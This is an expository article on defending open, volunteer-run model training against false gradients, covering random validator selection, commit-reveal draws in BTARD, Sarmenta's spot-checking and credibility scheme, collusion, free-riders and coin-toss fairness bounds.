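# Unpredictable validator assignment and collusion resistance in peer gradient checking

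## Checking a peer's gradient at random

Peer gradient checking is a defence for machine-learning models that strangers train together over the internet. Each participant, or peer, contributes calculations to one shared model. The system occasionally picks some peers to repeat the calculations of others, and it removes any peer whose results fail the check. Whether this deters attackers depends largely on how the system picks peers and times the checks. An attacker who knows when a check is coming can behave honestly for that step, and one who runs many of the peers may end up checking his own work.

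Folding@home and BOINC ran scientific computations on volunteers' computers long before anyone trained language models this way. Open training runs have since become large. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that peers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, with no list of approved participants. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

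### What a false gradient does

A neural network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The training program runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures its error, and calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect that error. The resulting list, one number per parameter, is the gradient. The program then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error and starts on the next batch.

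In data-parallel training every peer holds a copy of the whole model and computes a gradient on its own batch. The peers then average their gradients and all apply the same average, so that their copies stay identical. With n peers the shared update uses

ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n.

A central server can do the averaging, but its traffic grows with every peer that joins. Most systems therefore use all-reduce, a family of protocols in which the machines average among themselves and each one receives the result. In the "butterfly" version, each peer collects one slice of the gradient from everyone, averages it and sends the average back. Each peer then sends roughly one gradient's worth of data, however many peers there are.

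Avraham and colleagues estimate that a single exchange for a billion-parameter-scale model takes tens of minutes over a residential uplink. Agora's machines therefore average only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, and the peers of Covenant-72B take 30 steps alone before sending a compressed record of the total change. Neither method removes the problem of trust, because the averages still include numbers that nobody saw the peers compute.

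A plain average gives no protection against one bad gradient. Suppose 16 peers submit values for a single parameter, and 15 of them send 1. If the last peer sends −31, the average is −1 instead of 1, and the model moves the same distance in the opposite direction. A peer that knows the other gradients can set the average to any value. A peer that deliberately submits a false gradient is called a poisoner.

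One defence is to limit how much any one gradient can change the result. Lidin and colleagues rescale each contribution relative to the median size. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) uses a clipping rule that limits the influence of any gradient further than a distance τ from the centre of the group. Under this rule, if b of the n peers collude, they can still shift the result by up to τ·b/n in a direction of their choice at every step, for thousands of steps. Colluders can also keep their gradients within the normal spread of honest ones, so that an outlier filter catches little.

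The model, the batch and the training settings determine the correct gradient, up to rounding error, so anyone with the same inputs can recompute it and compare it with the one a peer submitted. This recomputation check does not depend on how plausible the submitted gradient looks.

### Why only a sample

Checking every gradient this way means computing every gradient twice. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on verifying training that splits a model's layers between machines, states that a method trains twice as fast if it doesn't duplicate each worker. Few open projects could devote half of their donated hardware to checking.

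So systems check a sample. In BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce, where "Byzantine" means free to misbehave in any way), a protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues, one or two of 16 peers check instead of training at each step, which uses at most an eighth of the computing power. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks 1% of contributions in federated learning, where participants train a model together but keep their data private. Its checks run under encryption-like protection and are very slow, so sampling made verification and averaging about 98.6 times faster than checking everything.

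Some open runs replace recomputation with a test that takes less compute. Covenant-72B uses Gauntlet, which scores peers by whether their contributions lower the model's error on a small amount of data. Validators still could not check every peer. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run that *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes, they could evaluate five peers per round, while the average included the 15 with the highest scores. This kind of score measures usefulness, which is related to honesty, but it can more easily miss a gradient that helps on the test data and does harm elsewhere than recomputation can.

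### One check from start to finish

BTARD gives the clearest example of a full check, because its training data are public and every peer can reproduce every other peer's work.

1. At each step a peer starts from the shared model and a public random seed that determines its batch. The seed comes from the previous step's random draw combined with the peer's number, so the peer cannot shop around for a convenient batch.
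2. The peer computes its gradient and publishes a hash of each slice. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Publishing it is a commitment: the peer can no longer swap the gradient for another without everyone noticing.
3. The peers exchange slices, clip and average them, and update the model.
4. A random draw, to which all peers contribute, picks m validators and m targets. Each validator checks one target.
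5. The validator takes the same model and seed, repeats the target's calculation, and compares the result with the published hashes.
6. If they differ, the validator accuses the target. All other peers then repeat the calculation for themselves. They ban the target if the accusation is right and the accuser if it is wrong.

The last step deters false accusations, because a malicious validator that accuses an honest peer loses its own place. However, because of the order of the steps, a false gradient has already entered the model by the time the validator finds it. BTARD removes the peer responsible and relies on later honest training steps to repair the damage. OPFL holds contributions back until its checks finish, but a false gradient that isn't sampled still enters the model.

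In many training set-ups, "the same inputs" means more than the same model and batch. *ReplayAudit* (2026) also includes the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the dataset. The order of addition also matters because computers round after each operation, so adding the same terms in a different order can change the sum slightly. The replay algorithm in *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore processes the shares of many machines on one device, in a fixed order that follows the original averaging.

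Checking gradients is harder when peers use different graphics cards, because honest results differ and an exact hash comparison would reject them. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) built *OVIG*, a system for auditing a hired training provider. They measured how much honest gradients differ across ten types of card and rejected only differences beyond that range. Before they added a safety margin, the rule wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. An attacker could still try to manipulate the model with gradients that stay within the tolerance, so they tested an attack designed to do this. None of their attempts succeeded.

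Recomputation cannot detect sabotage by a peer that computes correctly on poisoned data, because the validator repeats the calculation on the same data and gets the same answer. BTARD reduces this risk by assigning batches from a public dataset. OPFL, where the data are private, leaves the problem to other defences.

### Four conditions on the draw

Sampling saves work only if a cheating peer has to assume that an honest peer might check any step. To ensure this, the random draw must meet four conditions, all of which are necessary.

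1. The draw comes after the work is committed. Suppose a perfectly fair die picks validators and targets, but everyone sees the result before publishing their hashes. A poisoner waits for the roll, sends an honest gradient when an honest peer is about to check it, and sends a false one otherwise. Nobody ever catches it. Gorbunov and colleagues let peers merge several random draws into one and run it in the background, subject to a single restriction: all peers must have declared their hashes first.

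2. Nobody can predict the draw. Good timing is no help if the outcome was never in doubt. A rota that checks peer 1 at step 1 and peer 2 at step 2 can announce each name after the hashes are in, and a poisoner will still have planned around it for weeks. A random-number generator with a publicly known seed has the same weakness, even though its output looks random.

3. Nobody can steer the draw. An outcome that nobody could foresee may still give way to someone who sees it early and can force a repeat. If a poisoner faces a one-in-four chance of an honest check and can reject one unwelcome result, its risk drops to one in sixteen. Another route is to search for a lucky commitment. If the hash of a peer's own work decided which parts to check, the peer could alter its work slightly, hash it again, and go on until the choice suited it. OVIG blocks this by mixing in a public random value that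 appears only after the provider has posted its commitments.

4. Nobody can fill the checking roles with false identities. A lottery can be late, unpredictable and fair, and be worthless because one person holds most of the tickets. When a colluder draws another colluder as its target, it can approve the work without looking, and Gorbunov and colleagues note that neither of them suffers for it. Their protocol assumes that colluders make up less than half of the peers. On an open network that assumption needs support, since one actor can pose as many participants (so-called Sybil identities) unless each new identity costs something, such as computation or money.

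Recent work on replay has mostly focused on problems other than validator assignment. OPFL and OVIG both give the checking to a committee, assume that most of its members are honest, and leave its selection to other protocols. OPFL's attack experiments also assume an audit in every tested case. No attack got past the check, which is good evidence that replay can detect a false gradient, but the experiments don't show how often an honest checker would examine one.

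### Poisoners and free-riders

Some participants send false gradients to avoid work rather than to harm the model. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019) introduced the term "free-rider" for participants who report made-up updates, for instance to save computing resources. The simplest method is to send random numbers. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, studied participants who want the finished model without contributing any data. Such participants can return the model unchanged, which a server detects easily, or add noise to make it look trained. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a subtler method, in which the participant submits the difference between two earlier versions of the shared model because it resembles a real update.

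A recomputation check treats all of these like sabotage, because the numbers do not match. Penalties are another matter. Su and colleagues, in OVIG, work out when honest training pays better than cheating for a provider that has locked up a deposit:

(p − η)(R + L) > (C_train − C_dev) + (1 − p)V.

Here p is the chance that the audit catches the cheat, η is the chance that it wrongly rejects honest work, R is the reward, and L is the part of the deposit lost after a failed audit. C_train is the cost of honest training and C_dev is the cost of what the cheat does instead, so the cheat saves C_train − C_dev. V is the private value the cheat gets from a false result that is accepted.

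For a free-rider, V is about zero, and the saving cannot exceed the full cost of training. As an invented example, suppose training costs 100 and pays 120, the audit catches a cheat one time in ten, and the false-rejection rate is the 0.5% that Su and colleagues use. A free-rider who does nothing saves 100, and a penalty of about 933 is enough to make that unprofitable. A poisoner who does all the honest work saves nothing, but if they value a backdoor in the model at 10,000, the penalty has to exceed about 94,600 to make the attack unprofitable.

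Nobody setting the deposit knows V, which is a bigger problem than the size of that number. OVIG assumes that participants weigh expected payoffs, and a poisoner with a strong enough motive will accept losing the deposit to carry out the attack. Free-riding is an easier problem in this respect, but validators can free-ride too. A validator who reports a pass without recomputing the gradient saves all the work of computing it, and if the target was cheating, the effect is the same as collusion.

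Bans work better against free-riders than against poisoners, for similar reasons. A banned free-rider loses the rewards or the model it came for, while a poisoner loses only an identity and can come back with another if identities are easy to create. A system can limit the harm a determined poisoner does before removal by using clipping to reduce the damage per step and random checks to reduce the number of steps it attacks. Gorbunov and colleagues tested this combination on a small image classifier with 16 peers, seven of them malicious. The seven behaved honestly until step 1,000 and then attacked at every step. Honest validators usually got all of them banned within 150 steps.

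## Bayanihan: random checks by a trusted supervisor

Early volunteer-computing projects had an easier checking problem than open training runs, because a single server that everyone trusted handed out all the work. Sarmenta's *Volunteer Computing* (2001) described Bayanihan, which let people donate computing time by opening a web page, and calculated how much damage malicious volunteers could do to it.

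In his model, the server divides a computation into batches of independent jobs. Each volunteer's machine, or worker, repeatedly fetches a job and returns an answer. Some workers are saboteurs, which return false answers on purpose. To find them, the server mixes in test jobs whose answers it already knows, a method called spot-checking. If a worker gets a test wrong, the server discards all of that worker's answers from the batch and, where possible, bars it from further work (blacklisting). The server does all the checking itself, so no saboteur can be checked by an accomplice. BTARD has no such server, and its checkers may collude.

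### How long a saboteur survives

Suppose each job is a test with probability q, and a saboteur cheats on a random share s of its jobs. It can't tell which jobs are tests. It fails only when it cheats on a test, which happens with probability qs on each job, so its chance of getting through N jobs is

(1 − qs)^N.

Only the answers of surviving workers count. If saboteurs make up a share f of the workers at the start, the survivors at the end are the honest workers, 1 − f, and the lucky saboteurs, f(1 − qs)^N. The share of false answers among those the server accepts is therefore

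ε = s·f(1 − qs)^N / [(1 − f) + f(1 − qs)^N].

A saboteur that cheats all the time soon fails a test, and one that hardly ever cheats does little harm. The full expression has no neat maximum, so Sarmenta maximised a slightly larger one, which comes down to maximising s(1 − qs)^N. The best cheating rate is then

s = 1 / (q(N + 1)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. In other words, the saboteur should plan on about 1/q false answers in total, however long the batch is. Even then, the error rate stays below

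f/(1 − f) · 1/(qNe), where e ≈ 2.718.

If 20% of workers are saboteurs, the check rate is 10% and each worker does 50 jobs, a saboteur that always cheats survives with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the final error rate is 0.13%. A cleverer saboteur cheats on about 20% of its jobs and survives 37% of the time, which raises the error rate to 1.7%, still far below the 20% that the server would get with no checks. Batches ten times as long would cut the bound on the error rate to a tenth, because each saboteur would spread the same small number of false answers over more work.

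Much of this protection comes from throwing away a saboteur's earlier answers. That is easy when jobs are independent, but each step of a training run builds on the last. To get the same protection, a training system would have to restore a copy of the model from before the first false gradient. Otherwise, at a 10% check rate, a peer that always cheats gets an average of nine false gradients into the model before a check catches one.

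### The cost compared with voting

The usual alternative was to give the same job to several workers and accept an answer once m of them agreed. With m = 2, voting does every job two or three times. If saboteurs always cheat and their false answers match, its error rate is f²(3 − 2f). Spot-checking at 10% needs only 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, jobs for each useful answer. Sarmenta's formulas give these error rates for 50 jobs per worker:

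| Saboteurs | Voting, two matching answers | Spot-checking at 10%, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 0.73% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.07% |

Spot-checking takes less computation in every row, but voting becomes more accurate when saboteurs are rare, because a wrong result passes only if two of them are assigned the same job.

Sarmenta also tested both methods on real machines drawing a fractal image. With five honest workers and five saboteurs, half of the results that voting accepted were false. Spot-checking reduced this to 17% at a check rate of 10% and to 4% at a rate of 20%, even though he let each saboteur rejoin under a new name one second after the server caught it.

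### When a banned saboteur returns

A lasting blacklist needs identities that are hard to replace. Sarmenta noted that anyone could open a new email account in minutes and that many internet providers gave customers a new IP address each time they connected. Asking for a home address and telephone number would put off saboteurs, but also many honest volunteers.

Without a blacklist, a saboteur can do l jobs under one name, leave before the server catches it, and return under a new one. The error bound is then roughly f/(ql), which doesn't depend on batch length, so the server can no longer reduce errors by making batches longer. In the example with 20% saboteurs and 10% checks, Sarmenta's more exact formula gives an error rate of up to 3.6% if saboteurs keep a name for all 50 jobs, and 11.7% if they change it every ten. If they change it after every job, the checks have almost no effect and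 the rate is 18%.

He suggested making newcomers wait for the next batch, though this wastes honest newcomers' time. The server could also keep sending work to a saboteur it has caught and ignore the answers, so the saboteur doesn't know it needs a new name.

Sarmenta's more ambitious answer was to make workers earn trust. The server gives each worker a credibility, which is its estimate of the chance that the worker's next answer is right. Without blacklisting, a worker that has passed k tests has a credibility of 1 − f/k, where f is the assumed fraction of saboteurs. If f is 20%, a newcomer starts at 80% and reaches 96.7% after six tests and 99.9% after 200. The server gives the same job to more workers until the estimated chance that an answer is right passes a chosen threshold. Two workers at 96.7% who agree bring that estimate to about 99.9%, if they err independently. A saboteur that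 changes its name loses its record and starts again at 80%.

Sarmenta's first experiments had used fewer than 20 machines, so he simulated 200 workers in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. He calculated that with 20% saboteurs and a target of one false answer in a million, plain voting would multiply the work by more than 32. Credibility with blacklisting multiplied it by about three. When he also counted every lost vote as a failed test, the figure fell to just over 2.5, even without blacklisting.

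*Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that the scheme is vulnerable to a saboteur that behaves well until the server trusts it and then starts to cheat. Sarmenta had noticed a version of this problem near the end of a batch, when a saboteur has little left to lose and its credibility is highest. He proposed checking more often towards the end and limiting how many passed tests could count, but left the analysis to later work.

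### Recognising the test

The survival formula assumes that a saboteur can't tell a test from an ordinary job. This was doubtful in Bayanihan's own implementation, because the server computed the answer to one job at the start of each batch and used that job for every test. The saboteurs in Sarmenta's experiment cheated on everything, so they never took advantage of the repetition. A slightly better saboteur would have noticed the repeated job, answered it correctly and cheated on the rest.

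Sarmenta did warn about repeated tests in one kind of project, the search for the key to an encrypted message. Nearly every correct answer in such a search is "not found", and a lazy worker can return that without looking. To catch such a worker, the server needs a job known to contain a key, but it has few of these, if any, and saboteurs can learn to recognise them.

Watanabe and Fukushi (2010), in *Generalized Spot-Checking for Reliable Volunteer Computing*, argued that nobody had a reliable way of making tests that looked like ordinary work, and that credibility-based voting could guarantee little without them. They changed the credibility formula to account for workers sometimes recognising tests.

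Saboteurs who recognise nine tests out of ten reduce a nominal check rate of 10% to an effective rate of 1%, though the server still spends the same resources on testing. In the example with 50 jobs, their best strategy is then to cheat on every job they don't recognise as a test, which raises the error rate from 1.7% to about 13%.

In *SERENE* (Esmaeili and Mtibaa, 2024), colluding workers keep a list of the jobs they have seen and answer honestly whenever one is repeated. The proposed system therefore repeats real jobs instead of using special tests, and sends each repeat only to workers that haven't had that job before. Colluders who pooled their lists could still recognise the repeat. Systems that recompute a gradient after the peer has submitted it avoid this problem, because the checker picks from ordinary work and there is no special test to recognise. The attacker can then only try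 to predict which piece of work the checker will pick.

### Groups that agree on a wrong answer

Sarmenta assumed that different saboteurs could give matching false answers, but that each decided on its own when to cheat. Silaghi and colleagues dropped the second assumption. In their model, colluders contact one another when a job arrives and cheat only if they hold a majority of the votes on it, so the server never records them on the losing side of a disagreement.

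Saboteurs who collude do far more damage than those who act independently, even when they are equally common and cheat at the same rate. One of the paper's comparisons assumes 3.5% saboteurs, a cheating rate of 3.35% and three votes per job. The formulas give about four false results per million if the saboteurs act independently and about 240 if they collude. To counter collusion, the paper proposes delaying the verdict and looking for suspicious patterns across many votes. This requires an honest majority and assumes that the colluders don't know about the analysis.

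Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems*, warned that collusion could badly affect systems that use votes as checks. This applies to Sarmenta's lowest-overhead variant, which treats workers who lose a vote as if they had failed a test. If colluders win the vote, the server removes the honest worker.

The timing of the copies also matters. SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life, sent every job to two participants. Goodrich (2009), in *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations*, calculated that if 5% of participants collude and both copies go out together, both go to colluders 0.25% of the time. The colluders can tell when this happens and forge those results without risk, even though the project does all its work twice.

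Goodrich's solution was to send the second copy only after the first answer came back. A colluder then has to decide whether to cheat before it knows who will get the copy. Drawing validators after peers have committed to their gradients works on the same principle. If only 1% of participants collude and the server duplicates everything, each false answer has a 99% chance of being checked by an honest participant. False identities weaken this defence, so Goodrich suggested checking newcomers more heavily at first and less as they return correct results.

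### Cheats who weigh the odds

A check can also work by making cheating a bad bet. Let P be the chance that the server catches a cheat on a given job. Honest work on the job brings a benefit B, cheating without getting caught brings U, and getting caught costs C. Goodrich's condition for honesty to pay is B > (1 − P)U − PC, which rearranges to

P(U + C) > U − B.

The right-hand side is the extra gain from cheating. U + C is the full penalty, since a cheat who is caught loses C and also misses out on U. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught times the penalty exceeds the gain. The condition for OVIG in the previous section also accounts for the risk that an audit rejects honest work. Goodrich gives the example of a volunteer who only wants to appear on a list of top contributors. Removal would hurt that person at least as much as cheating could help, so a 50% chance of detection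 is enough to deter cheating.

Much rarer checks can be enough, according to Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro (2013), in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion*. They modelled the workers as players in a game, with some of them in secret groups that cheat together or stay honest together. With some probability p the server verifies the answers itself, then rewards the honest workers and fines the cheats. Otherwise it accepts the majority answer and pays either everyone or no one. If a job costs c to compute, the reward is R, the fine is L and a group has g members, every group prefers honesty when

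p > c / (g(R + L)).

Suppose c is 1, R is 2 and L is 8. A lone worker stays honest if the server verifies more than 10% of the time, and a group of five stays honest if it verifies more than 2% of the time. Collusion helps the server because an honest group computes the answer once and shares it, while the server would fine every member of a cheating group. The server doesn't know who belongs to which group, so it has to verify often enough to keep lone workers honest. For volunteers whose idle computers cost them nothing, c is zero and any chance of verification above zero is enough.

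However, if the server pays only the majority when it doesn't verify, colluders gain by outvoting the rest. With the same reward and fine, the server then has to verify more than one time in six, even when computing is free.

Fernández Anta and colleagues state that their workers want to maximise their own benefit and are "not destructively malicious". A poisoner is different and, as with OVIG's deposits, may value sabotage more than avoiding any penalty. If a worker gains 1 from honest work, loses 2 if removed and gains 100 from successful sabotage, Goodrich's condition requires the server to catch more than 97% of attempts. Silaghi and colleagues note that volunteer projects have no means of fining anyone, so these projects can't easily raise the removal penalty C.

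A check rate high enough to keep selfish workers honest may still be far too low to stop a poisoner who is willing to be banned after doing the damage. A server that checked one gradient in a thousand at random would accept an average of 999 false ones before catching the first.

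## BTARD: choosing validators by commit and reveal

BTARD has no trusted server, so its peers have to choose validators themselves, even though almost half of the peers may be colluding. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that the colluders know everything about the run except the honest peers' private keys and the inner workings of the random draw.

### One training step in order

Each peer computes a gradient and averages one slice of everyone's gradients. It could cheat at either job, so the protocol makes it commit to both results before validators are chosen.

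| Order | What happens | What this settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every peer publishes a hash of each slice of its gradient | The gradients |
| 2 | Peers exchange slices. Each peer clips and averages one slice and publishes a hash of the result | The averages |
| 3 | All peers take part in one random draw | The m validators, their m targets and the test of the averages |
| 4 | Peers publish a few numbers for that test and update the model | Whether the averages look right |
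| 5 | Validators recompute their targets' gradients while the other peers compute new ones | Whether the hashes match |
| 6 | A validator that finds a mismatch accuses its target, and all peers repeat the calculation | Whom the peers ban |

The draw gives all peers the same random number, and each peer applies the same public rule to it to choose m validators and m targets. All peers therefore arrive at the same list without anyone appointing the validators. The 2m chosen peers are all different, so no peer can check itself.

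The averages need a separate check, because a peer could receive correct slices and send back a false average. Sending every gradient to every peer would expose this but use far too much bandwidth, so the draw also picks a random direction. Each peer publishes how far its own clipped slice lies from the published average along that direction. If the average is right, these numbers add up to zero. Colluders can publish false numbers to bring the sum to zero, so validators recheck the numbers as well as the gradient.

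Both checks fail if the draw comes before the hashes, because the colluders then know when they can cheat without being caught. In a run with 64 peers, 31 of them colluding, and four validators per step, an honest validator checks about one colluder per step. That colluder can compute an honest gradient while the other 30 send false ones, and they can repeat this at every step. Similarly, a peer that knows the test measures only the first of two parameters can falsify the average of the second as much as it likes, and the sum will still be zero.

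### The draw, line by line

Gorbunov and colleagues set out the draw in seven steps.

1. Each peer i picks a random string xᵢ of k bits.
2. It also picks a long random string sᵢ, called a salt, and publishes the hash h(i‖xᵢ‖sᵢ). The bars mean that it joins its identifier, its string and its salt end to end before hashing them.
3. Everyone waits until all the hashes are in.
4. Each peer reveals xᵢ and sᵢ.
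5. Everyone hashes the revealed values again and compares the results with the hashes from step 2.
6. If a peer reveals nothing, or reveals values that don't match its hash, the others stop trusting it and repeat the draw.
7. Otherwise they combine all the strings with XOR. In each position, the result is 1 if an odd number of strings have a 1 there, and 0 if not.

Peers sign all their messages and ban anyone who sends out two conflicting versions, so that everyone works from the same hashes.

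Suppose three peers use four-bit strings to choose one validator and one target. They read the result as a number from 0 to 15 and have agreed on this key:

| Result | Check |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Peer 1 checks peer 2 |
| 2 or 3 | Peer 1 checks peer 3 |
| 4 or 5 | Peer 2 checks peer 1 |
| 6 or 7 | Peer 2 checks peer 3 |
| 8 or 9 | Peer 3 checks peer 1 |
| 10 or 11 | Peer 3 checks peer 2 |
| 12 to 15 | Draw again |

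Peer 1 picks 1011, peer 2 picks 0110 and peer 3 picks 1111. The first two strings combine to 1101, and adding the third gives 0010, or 2, so peer 1 checks peer 3. Each of the 16 strings peer 3 could have picked leads to a different result, so if peer 3 picks at random, all 16 results are equally likely, whatever the other two do. One honest peer is enough to make the draw random, as long as everyone finishes it.

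The salt stops peers from working out a string from its hash. Without it, peer 3 could hash all 16 possible strings with peer 1's identifier and see which one gives peer 1's hash. After doing the same for peer 2, it would know that their strings combine to 1101, and it could commit to 0111 instead of 1111. The result would then be 1010 (10 in decimal), and peer 3 would be checking peer 2 instead of being checked itself. A long salt creates far too many possibilities to try.

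The identifier prevents copying. Without it, peer 3 could publish a copy of peer 2's hash, wait for peer 2 to reveal its values, and reveal the same ones. Two identical strings cancel out under XOR, so the result would be peer 1's string. If peer 1 was colluding with peer 3, it could have chosen that string to suit them both. To control the result completely this way, colluders would have to cancel every honest string, which takes at least as many colluders as honest peers. With fewer, at least one honest string would remain and the result would still be random. With the identifier, the copy fails in step 5, because everyone hashes peer 3's values together with the number 3.

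### Blum's coin toss by telephone

The draw is a many-player version of a two-player protocol. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. Neither will trust a toss that only the other can see.

His solution uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Alice picks a secret number, applies the function and tells Bob the result. Bob guesses some property of the number, such as whether it is odd or even. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob checks it against the result she sent earlier and sees whether he guessed right. Alice's first message is a commitment, which prevents her from changing her number after hearing the guess without letting Bob work out the number before he guesses.

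A commitment of this kind only works if Alice can't find a second number that gives the same result and has the opposite property. Blum used squaring to ensure this. Suppose Bob multiplies the primes 7 and 11 and sends Alice the product, 77. Alice picks 9, squares it to get 81, divides by 77, and sends Bob the remainder, 4. Bob can work out that she started with 2, 9, 68 or 75, since all four lead to 4. Of these, 2 and 75 are in one class, and 9 and 68 are in the other. Bob guesses which class Alice's number is in. To cheat, Alice would need a number from each class. But if she had both 2 and 9, their difference would be 7, and she would have factored 77. For real use, Blum proposed the product of two 80-digit primes, which he believed 1,000 Cray-1 supercomputers could not factor in five years.

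BTARD uses an ordinary hash function instead of the squaring. Every peer commits to a string, so no peer acts as the guesser. Gorbunov and colleagues describe this extension to many players as widely known.

Blum also realised that Alice might hear Bob's guess, see that she had lost and claim that the guess never arrived. He therefore had both of them sign their messages, so that either could go to a judge, who would force the other to finish the protocol. The peers in BTARD can't force a peer to reveal its string, so they can only go on without it.

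### Withholding the last string

In the three-peer example, suppose peer 3 has sent a false gradient and committed to the string 1111. It waits for the other two to reveal their strings, then works out before they can that peer 1 is about to check it. Peer 3 can no longer change its string, but it can refuse to reveal it. If the only consequence is a new draw, one refusal cuts its risk of being checked from one in three to one in nine.

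Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, call this the last-revealer attack, a known weakness of blockchain draws such as Ethereum's RANDAO. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) uses the term "selective abort" for the more general tactic of discarding unwelcome outcomes until a good one comes up. A group can do this more easily than a single peer because colluders know one another's strings. They learn the result as soon as the last honest peer reveals, and any of them can then stop the draw.

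Clever design can't always remove this advantage. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that it can't be removed for two parties. The bias of a coin toss is the amount by which the chance of heads differs from one half. If two parties exchange messages over r rounds and always agree on the outcome when both are honest, then one of them can cheat and give the other's result a bias of at least

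1 / (8r + 2).

That is 10% for a single round and about 0.12% for 100 rounds. More rounds reduce the bias but never remove it.

The cheaters in Cleve's proof follow the protocol and deviate only by quitting at a chosen moment. At each point, each party has a fallback result that it would use if the other stopped responding. Before the first message, the two fallback results are independent, so for a fair coin they agree only half the time. By the end they always agree, so at least one message must noticeably raise the chance of agreement. The party about to send that message already knows something about the outcome that the other doesn't, and can quit or continue depending on which looks better.

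The same limit applies to larger groups when half of the members collude, because each half can act as one party, though the guaranteed bias is smaller. Moran, Naor and Segev later showed in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that Cleve's bound is close to the best possible. Repeating Blum's toss many times and taking the majority gives a bias of about 1/√r, while their two-party protocol reduces it to roughly 1/(4r).

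Completely fair draws are possible when most participants are honest, as Moran and colleagues also note. BTARD assumes an honest majority, so Cleve's theorem doesn't rule out a fair draw. But BTARD's draw isn't completely fair, because a single peer can stop it after seeing the result, even if the other 63 are honest. BTARD therefore bans everyone who aborts and starts again without them, which Gorbunov and colleagues say eliminates the bias.

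### What an abort costs the colluders

The ban works against a lone poisoner because aborting to avoid a check leads to the same ban as the check would have. The poisoner can still change the outcome of the draw, so the draw remains biased in the strict sense, but the poisoner can't benefit from that bias.

This resembles the fairness Blum wanted. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018) call it weak fairness in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, meaning that a cheat can spoil the toss, but not in their own favour. They found that it is much harder to achieve once players form coalitions. If at least two players want each outcome, no protocol can stop every coalition from raising its total winnings by quitting. Their coalitions can include all but one player, so the result doesn't rule out a fair draw under BTARD's assumptions. But in BTARD too, one member of a coalition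 can take the punishment while the others benefit.

Whether colluders benefit from aborting depends on m, the number of validators. Gorbunov and colleagues don't work this out, but it follows from their rules. Suppose every colluder has sent a false gradient, honest validators always detect false gradients, and the colluders want to lose as few identities as possible. With m = 1, a draw exposes at most one colluder. Aborting loses one identity and saves at most one, and the new draw may expose another colluder, so the colluders should never abort.

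With more validators, a draw can expose several colluders at once, and one of them can then abort to give the rest another chance. In the run with 64 peers, 31 colluders and four validators, the chance that a given pair sets an honest validator on a colluder is

(33/64) × (31/63) ≈ 0.254.

The average draw therefore exposes 4 × 0.254, or about 1.01 colluders. An abort followed by one more draw uses up 1 + 1.01 = 2.01 identities on average. If the colluders can abort again whenever it benefits them, the average falls to 1.94.

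| Colluders exposed | Chance | Identities lost by accepting the draw | Average loss after an abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 42% | 1 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 22% | 2 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 5% | 3 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 4 | 1.94 |

The colluders roughly break even by aborting when a draw exposes two of them, and they save about one identity when it exposes three. If they always make the better choice, their average loss for each step that they all attack falls from 1.01 identities to 0.94, about 7%. With eight validators, the saving is about 10%. The ban therefore leaves some bias, but the colluders gain little from it.

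Aborting doesn't help them falsify an average either. A new draw gives the test a new direction, but almost every random direction exposes a wrong average.

The bigger worry is a colluder that has been caught but not yet removed. In the detailed version of BTARD's training loop, a peer that fails the check on one step doesn't leave until the next step is over. It therefore seems to take part in one more draw, where it can force a repeat by withholding its string, without further penalty. Even with m = 1, this repeat would reduce the chance of exposing another colluder in that draw from about 25% to about 6%. Settling all accusations before the next draw would prevent this. Gorbunov and colleagues tested many kinds of false gradient, but no attacks on the draw.

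Cryptographers have continued to look for draws that no group would want to abandon. Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni (2024) describe several results showing that such draws are sometimes possible even when most players collude. According to *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (2025), the earlier protocols for a colluding majority assumed that each player wants exactly one outcome. That assumption doesn't fit BTARD's colluders, who would accept any draw that exposes few of them.

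### Volunteers who lose their connection

The other peers can't tell a withheld string from a failed internet connection, so the rule also bans honest volunteers who drop out after publishing a hash but before revealing the string. Leaving between draws does no harm.

Dropouts are common in volunteer training, as the Agora run showed. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) describes another run, in which volunteers trained a Bengali language model under "highly unstable" conditions. Gorbunov and colleagues trained their language model on 16 rented cloud machines, which probably had much steadier connections than volunteers' home computers.

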